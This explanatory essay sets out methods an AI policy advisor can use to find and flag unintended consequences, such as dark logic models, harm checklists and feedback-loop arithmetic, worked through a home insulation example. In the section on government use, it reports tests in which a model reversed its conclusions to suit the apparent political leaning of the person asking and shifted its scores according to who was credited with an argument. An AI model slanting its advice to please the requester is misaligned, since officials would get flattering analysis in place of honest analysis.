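# How an AI advisor should flag unintended consequences when proposing policy interventions

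## What unintended consequences are, and how AI models came to give policy advice

An unintended consequence of a policy is an effect that its makers did not aim for. Some are welcome, such as the large wildlife habitats that formed on strips of land armies kept empty during the Cold War. Researchers have studied the harmful ones more, because a government that learns of them late has usually already spent the money. In 2025 and 2026, officials in several countries took part of their policy advice from language models, which most people know as chatbots. These programs have learned from very large quantities of text to continue a passage word by word, and they can draft a housing or health policy in seconds. Whether the draft also covers other effects the policy may have depends on how people build, test and question the program.

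The modern study of unintended consequences goes back to "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", a 1936 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. By purposive action Merton meant conduct that has a motive and therefore involves a choice between alternatives, as a policy clearly does. He gave five reasons why such action has results that nobody expected. The most obvious is ignorance, because nobody can know everything that bears on the outcome, and people often have to act before they could find out. The second is error, which includes misjudging the situation or repeating a measure that worked before conditions changed. The third is immediate interest, when people want the first result so much that they do not consider the later ones. The fourth is basic values, when people act because they believe the action is right in itself, whatever follows. The last is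 the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes the conduct it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer, which helped to spur the labour organising that slowed the process.

Merton rejected any blanket statement for or against planning. His list of causes helps clarify what an advisor can do. Wide reading reduces ignorance and error. Immediate interest and basic values are harder to address, because the client could foresee the consequences but would rather not look. An advisor can help there only by raising consequences the client did not ask about.

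Later writers mostly replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended", as if the two words meant the same thing, but a harm can be unintended and still be anticipated. A minister may foresee a harm and accept it without aiming for it, or may miss a harm that the staff who will run the scheme see clearly. In both cases somebody anticipated the harm, so a competent advisor could have found it and included it in the advice.

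Gilbert (2026), drawing on experience inside the British government, argues in *How AI can transform policymaking* that with nearly all failed policies, nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, and in particular nobody asked the people who would have to deliver them. She recalls four men from the same school putting together positions overnight in Downing Street to be announced in the morning. She also cites an April 2022 directive in which the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Sixty years of research on labelling was relevant to that decision, including a fairly solid finding that negative labels lead other people to expect reoffending. Gilbert presumes the decision-makers had not read it. She concedes that she can find no causal study showing that the word "resident" itself reduces reoffending, and argues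 only that somebody should have weighed the literature.

This is an insider's testimony, not a count of failures. Her costliest case, a probation reform that the ministry launched in 2014 over the objections of probation staff, fits the argument badly because people did raise the problem. So a known harm can be left out of a decision because nobody asked about it or because nobody listened to the answer. An AI advisor can do a good deal about the first problem, but little about the second beyond putting the warning where the decision-maker will read it.

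### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a regional government wants to insulate 100,000 homes within a year, and an official asks an AI advisor for a plan. The request doesn't mention risks or side effects, but it includes a deadline, and meeting it is an immediate interest in Merton's sense.

The baseline is what would happen without the programme, which usually includes some change. Some owners would insulate their homes anyway, and energy prices would move. If 20,000 of the 100,000 homes would have been insulated within the year anyway, the programme adds 80,000. The same subtraction applies to harms, so damp that would have appeared without the programme does not count as one of its effects.

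A second-order effect occurs when people, markets or species respond to a policy's first effect. The first effect of the programme is a jump in demand for installers. Installers may then raise their prices, and firms with no experience may enter the trade, neither of which is part of the plan.

Sometimes the chain of causes returns to its starting point and forms a feedback loop. When higher prices put some households off, demand falls and prices ease again. This is a balancing loop, because it weakens the first change. A reinforcing loop strengthens the first change, as when people sign up after seeing a neighbour's finished house, and their own houses then persuade others.

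A flag is a warning in the advisor's answer that names a possible harm and how it would come about. An official can act on a flag such as "New firms may fill unsuitable walls and cause damp, because the region has too few inspectors to check 100,000 homes in a year." The statement "There may be unintended consequences" is not a flag, because it leaves out both the harm and its cause.

Unintended harms take several forms. A side harm is damage done by a policy that still reaches its goal, as when irrigation brings farmers water but also spreads schistosomiasis, a disease of parasitic worms that people catch from fresh water. An offset occurs when people's responses to a policy reduce its benefit. After the Australian state of Victoria made cycle helmets compulsory in 1990, head injuries fell, but fewer young people cycled, and the loss of exercise offset some of the health benefit. Displacement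 moves the harm elsewhere. In the 1990s, coca growing shrank in Peru and Bolivia under pressure from the authorities and expanded in Colombia. A backfire is a result opposite to the one intended. Irrigation can backfire when it leaves so much salt in the soil that yields fall below their original level.

Offset and backfire differ only in size. If G is the direct gain and R is the amount that people's responses take back, the net result is G − R. The policy has an offset when R is smaller than G and backfires when R is larger. An advisor that knows only the direction of a response cannot tell which to expect. The helmet law is a close case. A health model from Macquarie University in Sydney put the loss from reduced cycling above the gain from fewer head injuries, which would make such laws a backfire for health as a whole, but the result depends on how many people gave up cycling and what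 exercise they took instead. Whether displacement is visible depends on where one draws the boundary of the assessment. If the insulation programme draws installers away from the next region, it will look successful in the first region's accounts while waiting lists grow in the next.

### Language models in government offices

It is hard to say how much policy advice now comes from language models, but government use of AI is clearly growing. In 2026, New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency counted 545 uses at 59 public bodies in its *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, up from 272 in the previous round. Policy work was among the common areas, behind administration and technology. The total includes planned uses, and only 167 of the 545 were in operation.

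British figures from 2025 point to lighter use. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers by the FDA, a trade union. Nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative work such as managing meetings. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) covers the government's staff survey from autumn 2025, in which a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week and 71% expected it to change their job significantly within five years.

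These numbers are incomplete, because the uses that shape a policy most may never be recorded in a register. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects public information about chatbot use in the governments of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The British government's in-house chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October officials were winding it down, partly because commercial assistants had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that on many days he spends one or two hours using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, reflects, and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch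 requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

The best-known suspected case is the set of tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. AlgorithmWatch itself calls the link unprovable. If the link is real, though, officials were given warnings and went ahead anyway, so flagging consequences is only part of an advisor's job.

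The wording of a request can also change the advice. AlgorithmWatch had a model answer two emails about AI regulation, both asking what the evidence most strongly supported and requesting that uncertainties be acknowledged. The model judged strong rules better supported when the email was written in the name of a centre-left politician's office and leaned towards them, and reached the opposite conclusion when the email was written in the name of a centre-right politician's office and leaned against them. It reported medium confidence both times. In another test, a model scored an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt credited it to a university institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt credited it to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. The tests were small, and other changes of the same sort had no effect, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.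 If warnings about side effects change in the same way, an official who writes enthusiastically about the insulation programme will get a plan with fewer warnings.

### The limits governments set

Some governments restrict what officials may use AI for. Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reported in August that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not generate answers to members of parliament or the press with them. More often, the rules require a person to check the output. The British government's AI Playbook calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", and Germany's federal guidelines call for traceable results and human oversight. AlgorithmWatch objects that such documents require officials to review an answer but don't explain how to notice a slant that a fact-check would miss. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD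 does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

Even simple checks of AI output sometimes fail. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft policy on AI because an AI tool had apparently invented several of its academic citations. The communications minister admitted that the department had not spotted them before it asked the public for comment, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

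*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, July 2026) groups the usual concerns under five principles. Control means that policymakers decide what they use a model for and remain able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating the model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed. Fairness requires officials to ask who or what the model has under-represented and to fill those gaps from other sources. Transparency requires them to disclose that they used a model, and to give more detail when it supplied substance than when it only polished the language. The principles apply to four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policy.

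Checking against sources would have caught the South African citations, but it does much less to catch omissions. A plan for 100,000 homes can be accurate in every sentence and never mention damp. Fairness comes closest to covering this problem, and Fourie and colleagues point out that what is absent from a model's training data is largely absent from its output. However, their remedy relies on the official to notice the gap, and the official may have turned to the model because they lacked that very knowledge. This is a good reason to expect more of the advisor as well as its user.

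Experts still notice things that AI models miss, or at least did recently. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Turobov and Coyle, 2026) compared five experts' analysis of 63 United Nations documents on AI with the output of a statistical topic model and two workflows built on OpenAI's GPT models. The more successful workflow, a custom chatbot that followed a written protocol, returned 713 labelled passages, each with a quotation that a reader could check. The experts caught implicit relationships and unstated assumptions in the texts, while the AI models missed important context. Many side effects are overlooked because they depend on such assumptions. For example, a plan for 100,000 homes assumes there are enough trained installers, even if this is never written down. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model, and the gap has probably narrowed since. Turobov and Coyle recommend that an accountable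 officer in each department sign off on the workflow, and this recommendation does not depend on how good the model is.

Faced with the insulation request, then, an AI advisor has five tasks:

1. Find the effects of the programme, including the second-order ones.
2. Trace the feedback loops among them.
3. Add smaller options, such as a pilot, a delay, a reduced scale, or removing an existing measure that stands in the way.
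4. Say how likely each harm is.
5. Choose which harms to report, a choice on which the guidelines that AI companies write for their models also bear.

The advisor needs to identify effects before loops, because loops consist of effects. It should consider smaller options before estimating probabilities, because the chance of a harm depends on the size of the programme. Inspectors who could never keep up with 100,000 homes might manage 5,000. The last step is to select which warnings to include, since a long list of remote possibilities would obscure the two or three that ought to change the official's mind.

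## Finding the indirect effects of a proposal

Public health researchers developed most of the tools for finding a policy's indirect effects, and most of them work for housing or farming too. An AI advisor can combine them into a search with five steps:

1. Write out the chain of causes by which the policy should reach its goal.
2. At each link, ask who will respond and what they gain by responding.
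3. Go through a list of harm types.
4. Look for similar policies and find out what happened.
5. Ask who would bear each harm and who would notice it first.

### From the intended chain to a dark logic model

Evaluators call the written-out chain a logic model. In the insulation programme, the government offers a grant, households apply, firms hire and train installers, the installers fit the insulation, the homes lose less heat, and households burn less fuel. Almost every link rests on an assumption about how somebody will behave, and the second step is to question those assumptions. A firm that earns a fee per finished home makes more money by working faster. A family that could never afford to heat its bedrooms may now heat them, which is good for the family but offsets part of the fuel saving. A landlord with a newly insulated flat can ask for more rent.

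*Development of an overarching framework* (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024) points out that harm can arise at several points in the chain. It may come directly from the policy, as when a tax on sugary drinks cuts shopkeepers' income. It may come from an intermediate step, as when a campaign for physical activity persuades more people to cycle and some of them have accidents. It may also come from success, as when a skin cancer programme keeps people out of the sun and leaves them short of vitamin D. Harms that come from success are easy to overlook because the policy appears to be working. For example, a well-sealed home loses less heat, as intended, but it may also let less moisture escape.

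In 2015 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed adding a second diagram, a "dark logic model", beside the logic model to show how an intervention could cause harm. Their proposal was partly a response to a youth programme in England that gave 13- to 15-year-olds extra education, sport and mentoring to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Evaluators compared 27 programme sites with 27 similar areas and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among the girls who took part. The sites were not randomly assigned and many participants dropped out of the study, but the gap was large enough for the evaluators to judge the programme probably harmful. They had not worked out beforehand how it might cause harm, so they had not collected the data to test an explanation.

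Bonell and colleagues draw ideas for a dark logic model from three sources:

- **People's aims and the rules they work under.** The government set the youth programme's providers targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and paid less attention to whether they followed the programme's design. Providers could fill places with pupils whom schools sent in place of normal lessons, and those pupils may have come to see themselves as troublemakers.
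- **Similar policies, including some that worked and some that did harm.** An American programme with good results had not selected teenagers for risky behaviour. Other programmes had, and their participants encouraged one another.
- **People with local knowledge.** The managers of the youth agencies could have told the evaluators how anxious their staff were about the recruitment targets.

The researchers worked out this example when they already knew how the programme had ended. It shows that the method can lead to a plausible explanation, but not that anyone would have picked that explanation over the wrong ones in advance. Still, the insulation request is a close parallel, because its target of 100,000 homes also takes no account of quality.

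### Lists of harm types

In 2014, Theo Lorenc and Kathryn Oliver listed five categories of harm from public health policies. Direct harms follow from the behaviour the policy encourages, such as injuries from sport. Psychological harms include the distress of a false alarm from a screening test. Equity harms arise when a policy mostly helps the people who needed it least. Group and social harms come from singling people out or bringing them together, as the youth programme did. Opportunity costs are the benefits that the same money could have bought elsewhere.

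Stratil and colleagues developed the longer CONSEQUENT framework by revising two existing frameworks against 18 conceptual publications and 15 systematic reviews, then trying the result on four more reviews. Its eight categories of consequence are shown here with examples from their paper.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Health | A tax meant to improve diets may lead people to drink more alcohol |
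| Health system | Using operating theatres for COVID-19 patients delayed cancer surgery |
| Human rights | Locking down care homes restricted residents' freedom of movement |
| Acceptability and adherence | Presuming consent to organ donation may make people less willing to donate |
| Equality and equity | Closing schools may set back pupils from poor homes the most |
| Social and institutional | Vaccine mandates may divide families and feed protest movements |
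| Economic and resource-related | Lockdowns may bankrupt shops and restaurants |
| Ecological | Spraying against malaria may poison insects and animals that carry no disease |

A separate list covers eight mechanisms that produce such consequences: processes in the body, changes in behaviour, changes in how people perceive things (including risk), their options, their surroundings, social norms, markets and incentives, and larger systems such as hospitals or ecosystems. An advisor can start from a category and look for a cause, or start from a mechanism and ask what it might damage.

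The advisor needs the list of mechanisms because asking "who responds?" identifies only the harms that depend on how people respond. In Bangladesh, new wells replaced polluted surface water and reduced deaths from diarrhoea, but the groundwater contained arsenic, and the wells exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful amounts of it. This harm would have occurred even if nobody had changed their behaviour after the wells opened. The list's entry for environmental exposure would have prompted an advisor to ask what else was in the water. In the insulation programme, the same entry prompts the advisor to consider damp.

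CONSEQUENT leaves out opportunity cost because estimating it takes too many assumptions about what would have happened without the policy. That is reasonable for researchers classifying published harms, but an official deciding how to spend a budget needs the category, so an advisor should add it back. The advisor should also put extra effort into the ecological category, because Stratil and colleagues searched mainly health databases and found that studies rarely addressed ecological harm.

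Some evidence suggests that language models need such a list. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories about harms that AI-generated content might do in news media, based on an existing list of 50 harms under ten themes. When the prompt gave only a theme, GPT-4 kept returning to the same few harms over ten attempts. For well-being, nine stories in ten discussed mental harm and none mentioned physical harm. The model covered every listed harm in only one theme. When the prompt named each harm, GPT-4 wrote usable stories for 39 of the 50. Discrimination was one of the failures, perhaps because of the model's content filters, so even a complete checklist may leave gaps. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may cover more harms without a list.

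The model then rewrote each story as if the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act were in force, and 234 people rated both versions. On average, they rated the original stories 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.66 for severity, and the rewriting lowered severity by 0.38. In one rewritten story, a fabricated political scandal carries an "AI-generated" label and the readers all pay attention to the fact-checks. The model wrote the law's intended response into the story as a given, and an advisor most needs to question that assumption. The plausibility ratings also show only whether ordinary readers believed the stories, which may still be poor forecasts.

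Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, extended the method by having a model do the rating, after fitting its scores to those of lay raters. For political manipulation they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in about two billion ways, and a search algorithm looked for good combinations. It scored each one as

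F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public support for the measures, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. The paper stresses that M stands for perceived and not actual reduction. The formula also has no separate term for new harms that the measures might cause, beyond the cost to whoever must carry them out. The method may help an official choose among remedies for a known problem, but as a search for side effects it is incomplete.

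### A dark logic model for an alcohol programme

*Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* (Cook, Hargreaves and colleagues, 2018) includes a worked dark logic model in its plan for evaluating a programme in Greater Manchester. The programme gave local volunteers in small areas where drinking did a lot of damage two days of training as "alcohol health champions". The champions then gave people brief advice about alcohol and could take part in decisions on licences to sell it.

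The researchers began with the ordinary logic model, in which training and support give volunteers confidence, confident volunteers advise their neighbours and challenge licences, and drinking does less harm. Then they drew a grid with Lorenc and Oliver's five categories as rows and the three sources of ideas from Bonell and colleagues as columns. They filled in the cells one at a time and turned the result into a diagram.

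Each column listed different possible harms, though four of the 15 cells stayed empty. Thinking about institutions suggested that the communities in greatest need might be the least able to form a group. Studies of similar programmes suggested that volunteers would find it hard to switch off, and that neighbours might reject them as "do gooders". The project's advisory group pointed out that volunteers recovering from addiction could relapse, and that criminal record checks or fear of losing benefits might keep people from taking part.

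The grid has no entry for displacement, although Cook and colleagues note elsewhere in the same document that shops unable to get a licence inside an area might open just across its boundary. They raise this as a problem for choosing comparison areas but do not add it to the list of harms. An advisor can make the same mistake if it fills in a form without rereading its own analysis.

The trial later found no consistent effect on hospital admissions, emergency attendances, ambulance callouts, crime or antisocial behaviour within three years. In the main analysis, alcohol-related admissions were 13.4% higher after the programme began, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.3% to a rise of 30.1%. Other methods gave increases of 3.4% to 16.4%. The interval includes zero, so this is weak evidence that the programme backfired, an outcome the grid had not predicted. Possible explanations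 for the lack of benefit include too few trained volunteers and their reluctance to get involved in licensing.

This supports part of the grid, which had listed barriers to recruitment and the chance that commissioners would miss a better use of their money, the main harm of a programme that achieves nothing. The trial's main outcomes cannot show whether most of the other entries were right, because area-wide counts of admissions and crimes do not show whether a few volunteers relapsed or burned out. Anyone who wants to check a dark logic model later has to plan the measurements when drawing it.

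### Past policies and the people who notice first

The fourth step has a serious weakness because most evaluations don't record side effects. *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 mitigation measures matter* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde, 2021) cites an automated search of 1,369 reports and evaluations on programmes funded by the American aid agency USAID. Only 36 reported any unintended consequences. An advisor that finds favourable evaluations of a similar policy should therefore check whether the evaluators looked for harm, and tell the official if they didn't.

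An AI advisor should also separate harms that have happened from those that are only possible. *Harms and Negative or Unintended Consequences of Social Prescribing* (Papon, Schöpf and colleagues, 2026) reviewed schemes in which doctors refer patients to community activities or to services such as debt advice. It labelled a harm explicit if a study clearly identified it as an unwanted result, implicit if a study described such a result without calling it unwanted, and potential if a study only raised the possibility. An AI advisor could easily use the same labels.

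For the fifth step, an advisor usually can't consult anyone itself, but it can tell the official whom to ask and how. The wording of the question matters. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* (Oxman, Chesire and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a primary school programme on critical thinking about health. Teachers were supposed to report adverse outcomes and reported none, but in interviews some said that the extra work had caused them stress. For a later programme in secondary schools, the team adapted Lorenc and Oliver's categories and sent the draft to 70 experts, of whom 38 replied. Their ratings were favourable overall, but their written comments led to substantial revisions. If an official asks installers whether a list of risks looks right, they will probably agree, so it is better to ask them, "What would go wrong on your sites?"

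The choice of people to consult matters as much. Yahya, Cooper and Nazar (2025), in *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*, built a dark logic model for schemes that give patients hospital-level care at home, using documents, 12 interviews and a focus group. The interviews showed that some teams relied on hospital consultants who already had wards to run, which could delay decisions about patients at home. But all 12 interviewees were professionals, and seven were pharmacists. Relatives who care for patients overnight would know about other harms. Stratil and colleagues recommend including opponents of the policy too, since they have a motive to look for its faults.

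### Assuming that the policy has failed

A premortem can catch harms that the five steps miss. In this exercise, popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a group assumes that a plan has already failed badly and each member writes down why. Its best-known support is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The experiment counted reasons but did not test whether they were correct, so Klein overstated the result when he later described it as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

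In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and had them assess it in different ways. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are, but it doesn't show that the premortem finds the harms that later occur.

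These experiments involved people, and a language model may behave differently. Since GPT-4 kept returning to the same few harms, a single request to explain why the insulation programme failed would probably produce the most familiar disaster. It is better to run several premortems and specify a different failure each time: an installer has died, the money has run out, homes are damp, or tenants are worse off.

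### The list for 100,000 homes

For the insulation request, the procedure gives a list like the one below. The risk to installers comes first because an advisor that looked for similar policies would soon find Australia's 2009 home insulation programme, during which four installers died.

| Possible harm and its cause | Step that finds it | Who bears it | Who may notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms send untrained workers into hot roof spaces with live wiring, and some die | Similar policies | Installers | Emergency services, safety inspectors |
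| Rushed crews fill unsuitable walls or block vents, causing damp and mould | Who responds; mechanisms | Occupants, especially those with asthma | Occupants, family doctors |
| Insulation covers hot light fittings and starts fires | Similar policies; mechanisms | Occupants and neighbours | The fire service |
| Firms claim payment for poor or missing work | Who responds | Taxpayers and households | Auditors, householders |
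| Demand outruns supply and prices rise | Who responds | Households paying for their own work | Builders' merchants, customers |
| Installers leave the next region for better pay | Who responds | Households in the next region | The neighbouring government |
| Owners with time for paperwork take most of the grants | Harm types: equity | Tenants and poorer owners | Advice charities |
| Landlords raise rents after the work | Who responds | Tenants | Tenants' groups |
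| Families heat more rooms, so fuel use falls less than planned | Who responds | The region's emissions target; the families gain | Energy suppliers |
| Firms expand for one year of demand and then collapse | Who responds | Workers and older firms | Trade associations |
| Crews seal gaps where bats roost | Harm types: ecological | Bats | Local naturalists |
| Reports of bad work put people off later schemes | Harm types: acceptability | Future programmes | Staff answering calls from the public |
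| The budget can no longer pay for repairs to leaking roofs | Harm types: opportunity cost | Owners of homes in poor repair | Housing officers |

These are hypotheses, and some would prove wrong when checked. For example, the effect in the first row is much less likely if the region already licenses installers. Several of the effects also influence one another, as when reports of damp reduce demand and ease prices, and these feedback loops need separate treatment.

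The table shows why it helps to use more than one method. A model that only followed incentives would miss the bats and possibly the damp, while one that only filled in CONSEQUENT's categories could miss the loss of installers to another region, because no category covers places outside the programme. The last column gives an action the official can take on each harm, such as asking the fire service whether insulation has caused fires before, which it can answer within a day.

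### Too many harms, and reasons not to look

Checklists produce long lists. Papon and colleagues found 776 distinct harms in 105 studies of social prescribing, a fairly gentle policy, and no official will read that many warnings. The insulation table has only 13 rows, but it already lists a worker's death in the same format as a disturbed bat roost. Grouping harms by mechanism helps a little. *Unintended Consequences of COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures in Camps* applied CONSEQUENT to pandemic rules in camps and found that trust was central to how harms arose, so one remedy might address several of them. Stratil and colleagues advise tracing each path only in as much detail as the decision needs. The advisor must still shorten the list before it answers.

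Oliver, Lorenc and colleagues (2019) held a one-day workshop with 14 British policymakers, evaluators and researchers, reported in *Understanding the unintended consequences of public health policies*. Participants disagreed about whether unintended consequences can be predicted. Some thought prediction was impossible in most cases and warned that an exhaustive list gives an "illusion of control". Others pointed to practical measures such as running pilots and talking to the people who use a service.

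The participants also described reasons why officials may prefer not to look for side effects. Politicians want success stories and are under pressure never to admit reversing a policy, so acknowledging a side effect amounts to admitting failure. Governments sometimes keep a policy's goals vague on purpose, which makes it hard to say what counts as unintended. In the participants' experience, evidence of harm has to meet a higher standard of proof than evidence of benefit, and a costly or prominent policy is very hard to change once it has started. The choice of what to measure can also be political. Supporters of Scared Straight, a scheme that takes young people into prisons to deter them from crime, preferred an evaluation that measured awareness of prison immediately after the visit.

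The sample was only 14 people at one event, and another 12 accepted the invitation but then withdrew, so the most reluctant officials were probably absent. But the obstacles participants described also appear in Merton's account of immediate interest, and they affect when an advisor should speak. An official can lower the regional government's figure of 100,000 homes without embarrassing anybody before it is announced, but acting on the same warning afterwards would require a minister to retreat in public.

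## Tracing feedback loops and stating what is unknown about them

Several of the harms listed for 100,000 homes are part of feedback loops, which are circular chains of causes. System dynamics is the study of these loops. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded the field in the 1950s, and John Sterman, who later directed MIT's system dynamics group, became one of its main teachers.

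In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Forrester built a computer model of a declining city and used it to test policies. In the model, a programme of cheap housing made the decline worse because the new homes took up land that employers could have used and attracted more people than the city had jobs for. Critics objected that Forrester had used little data and left out the suburbs. The model shows how a housing programme could fail, but it does not show that a real one did.

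In *System Dynamics*, Sterman (2002) uses the term "policy resistance" for cases where a system responds to a well-meant intervention in a way that defeats it. In *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) says that people need to master feedback, stocks and flows, time delays, and nonlinearity (effects out of proportion to their causes) to understand such systems.

### Stocks, flows and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as the number of trained insulation crews in the region. Flows are the rates that change it, such as how many crews finish training and how many leave the trade each month. A government can double a budget in a day, but it can change a stock only through its flows, which causes many policy delays.

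Suppose, using invented figures, that the region has 100 crews, each crew insulates 200 homes a year, and training a new crew takes nine months. The target of 100,000 homes needs 500 crews, so the government pays to train 400 more, starting on the first day. The new crews start work with three months left and insulate 50 homes each. The old crews finish 20,000 homes and the new crews another 20,000, so the programme reaches 40% of its target even though everyone did what the plan asked. If demand then falls back to its old level, the region has 500 crews and work for only 100.

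People are bad at this kind of reasoning. In experiments Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman published in 2000, many MIT graduate students could not sketch the water level in a bathtub from a graph of the water flowing in and out. An official who reads that "training will expand to meet demand" may well picture the two rising together, so the advisor should show the arithmetic.

### Drawing a causal loop diagram

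A causal loop diagram joins variables with arrows, each with a sign. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (Liu, Yang and Jalali, 2025) gives the usual convention, in which a plus means that the two variables change in the same direction and a minus means that they change in opposite directions. A plus therefore doesn't mean "more" or "good". If fewer applications lead to lower prices, the link from applications to prices is still a plus. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) notes that this often confuses students, and it has confused language models too.

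An advisor can draw the diagram in five steps:

1. Name each variable as something that can rise or fall, such as "length of the waiting list".
2. Draw an arrow wherever one variable directly changes another. To find its sign, imagine that the first variable rises while everything else stays the same.
3. Ask what each affected variable changes in turn, and continue until the chain returns to its start or stops mattering to the decision.
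4. Count the minus signs around each closed loop. An even number, including zero, makes the loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing.
5. Mark the links that take a long time.

The counting rule works because each minus reverses the direction of the change, so two of them cancel out. The insulation programme has at least these five loops:

| Loop | Minus signs | Type | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
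| Applications → (+) prices → (−) applications | 1 | Balancing | None |
| Finished homes → (+) neighbours who have seen one → (+) applications → (+) finished homes | 0 | Reinforcing | Waiting for the work |
| Prices → (+) new firms → (+) trained crews → (−) prices | 1 | Balancing | Training |
| Waiting list → (+) hurried work → (+) damp → (−) applications → (+) waiting list | 1 | Balancing | Damp takes months to show |
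| Damp → (+) repair visits → (−) crews free for new homes → (−) waiting list → (+) hurried work → (+) damp | 2 | Reinforcing | Damp takes months to show |

The last loop is the most dangerous and probably the easiest to miss. Crews who return to repair bad work have less time for new homes, so the waiting list grows, and crews hurry more and do more bad work. A balancing loop can be bad news too. In the fourth row, the waiting list shrinks because people have heard that the insulation makes homes damp.

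### How much a loop changes the result

The sign of a loop does not give its size. For a simple loop that has settled down, the size follows from one formula. Let D be the direct effect of a policy, and let g be the share of each change that comes back after one trip around the loop. The direct effect D returns as gD, which returns as g²D, and so on:

total effect = D + gD + g²D + … = D / (1 − g)

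The sum settles only if g lies between −1 and 1. g is negative for a balancing loop and positive for a reinforcing one. An advisor can estimate g by multiplying the strengths of the links around the loop. If a 10% rise in applications raises prices by 5%, and a 5% rise in prices cuts applications by 2%, then g is 0.5 × −0.4, or −0.2.

| g | Total effect when D = 10 | Total effect if g is off by 0.1 either way |
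|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 to 7.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 9.1 to 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 16.7 to 25 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 33.3 to 100 |

The right-hand column matters most to an advisor. An error of 0.1 in g hardly changes the result of a balancing loop, but with a strong reinforcing loop the result could be anywhere from 33 to 100. If the advisor knows only that g is between 0.5 and 0.8, the total could be anything from 20 to 50. The result can also exceed the central estimate by much more than it can fall short of it. In 2007 the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used the same formula to explain why decades of research had done little to rule out very high estimates of global warming.

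The formula also applies to repairs of bad work in the programme. Suppose a tenth of all jobs need a second visit, and second visits take as long as first visits and fail as often. Then g is 0.1, and insulating 100,000 homes properly takes 100,000 / 0.9, or about 111,000 jobs. If three jobs in ten fail, it takes about 143,000. An inspector can measure this g by counting the jobs that need a second visit.

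When two loops pass through the same variable and are otherwise separate, their shares add. A reinforcing loop of 0.6 and a balancing loop of −0.3 give g = 0.3, which turns a direct effect of 10 into 14.3. An advisor that found only the reinforcing loop would forecast 25. Missing a loop can therefore cause a larger forecast error than poorly estimating a known one.

### Where the formula fails

If g is 1 or more, each trip around the loop returns at least as much as it started with, and the effect grows until it reaches a limit, such as the number of homes or the size of the budget. The formula doesn't work in this case. With g = 1.2 and D = 10, it gives −50 even though the true effect is growing. An advisor that suspects g is near 1 should identify the limit instead of reporting a total.

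Thresholds cause a different problem because they make g depend on the size of the policy. Inspectors can check only so many homes, so a repair rate measured on a small scheme may be far too low for a large one. Rushed work would raise the rate further as the waiting list grew.

The formula also gives the final effect but not how long it takes to reach it. Suppose g is 0.8 and each trip around the loop takes six months. After a year, the effect is 10 + 8 + 6.4 = 24.4, so an evaluation of the programme at that point would miss more than half of the eventual 50. Long delays in a balancing loop can make a quantity overshoot its resting point, as when high prices lead firms to train crews who all become available after demand has dropped.

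### The rebound effect in home insulation

Some families use more heating after insulation makes it cheaper to warm their homes. Energy researchers call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected energy saving that is lost to the extra heating. It is a balancing loop, because a lower bill leads families to heat their homes more, which raises the bill again.

In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell found estimates of the rebound for household heating from 0.6% to 60%, and judged 10% to 30% most likely. If engineers expect the programme to save 100 units of fuel, it would then save 70 to 90. A measured rebound r already includes every trip around the loop, so the correct value of g is −r / (1 − r). For a rebound of 30%, g is −0.43 and the saving is 100 / 1.43 = 70 units. An advisor that entered −0.3 instead would get 77 and promise too much.

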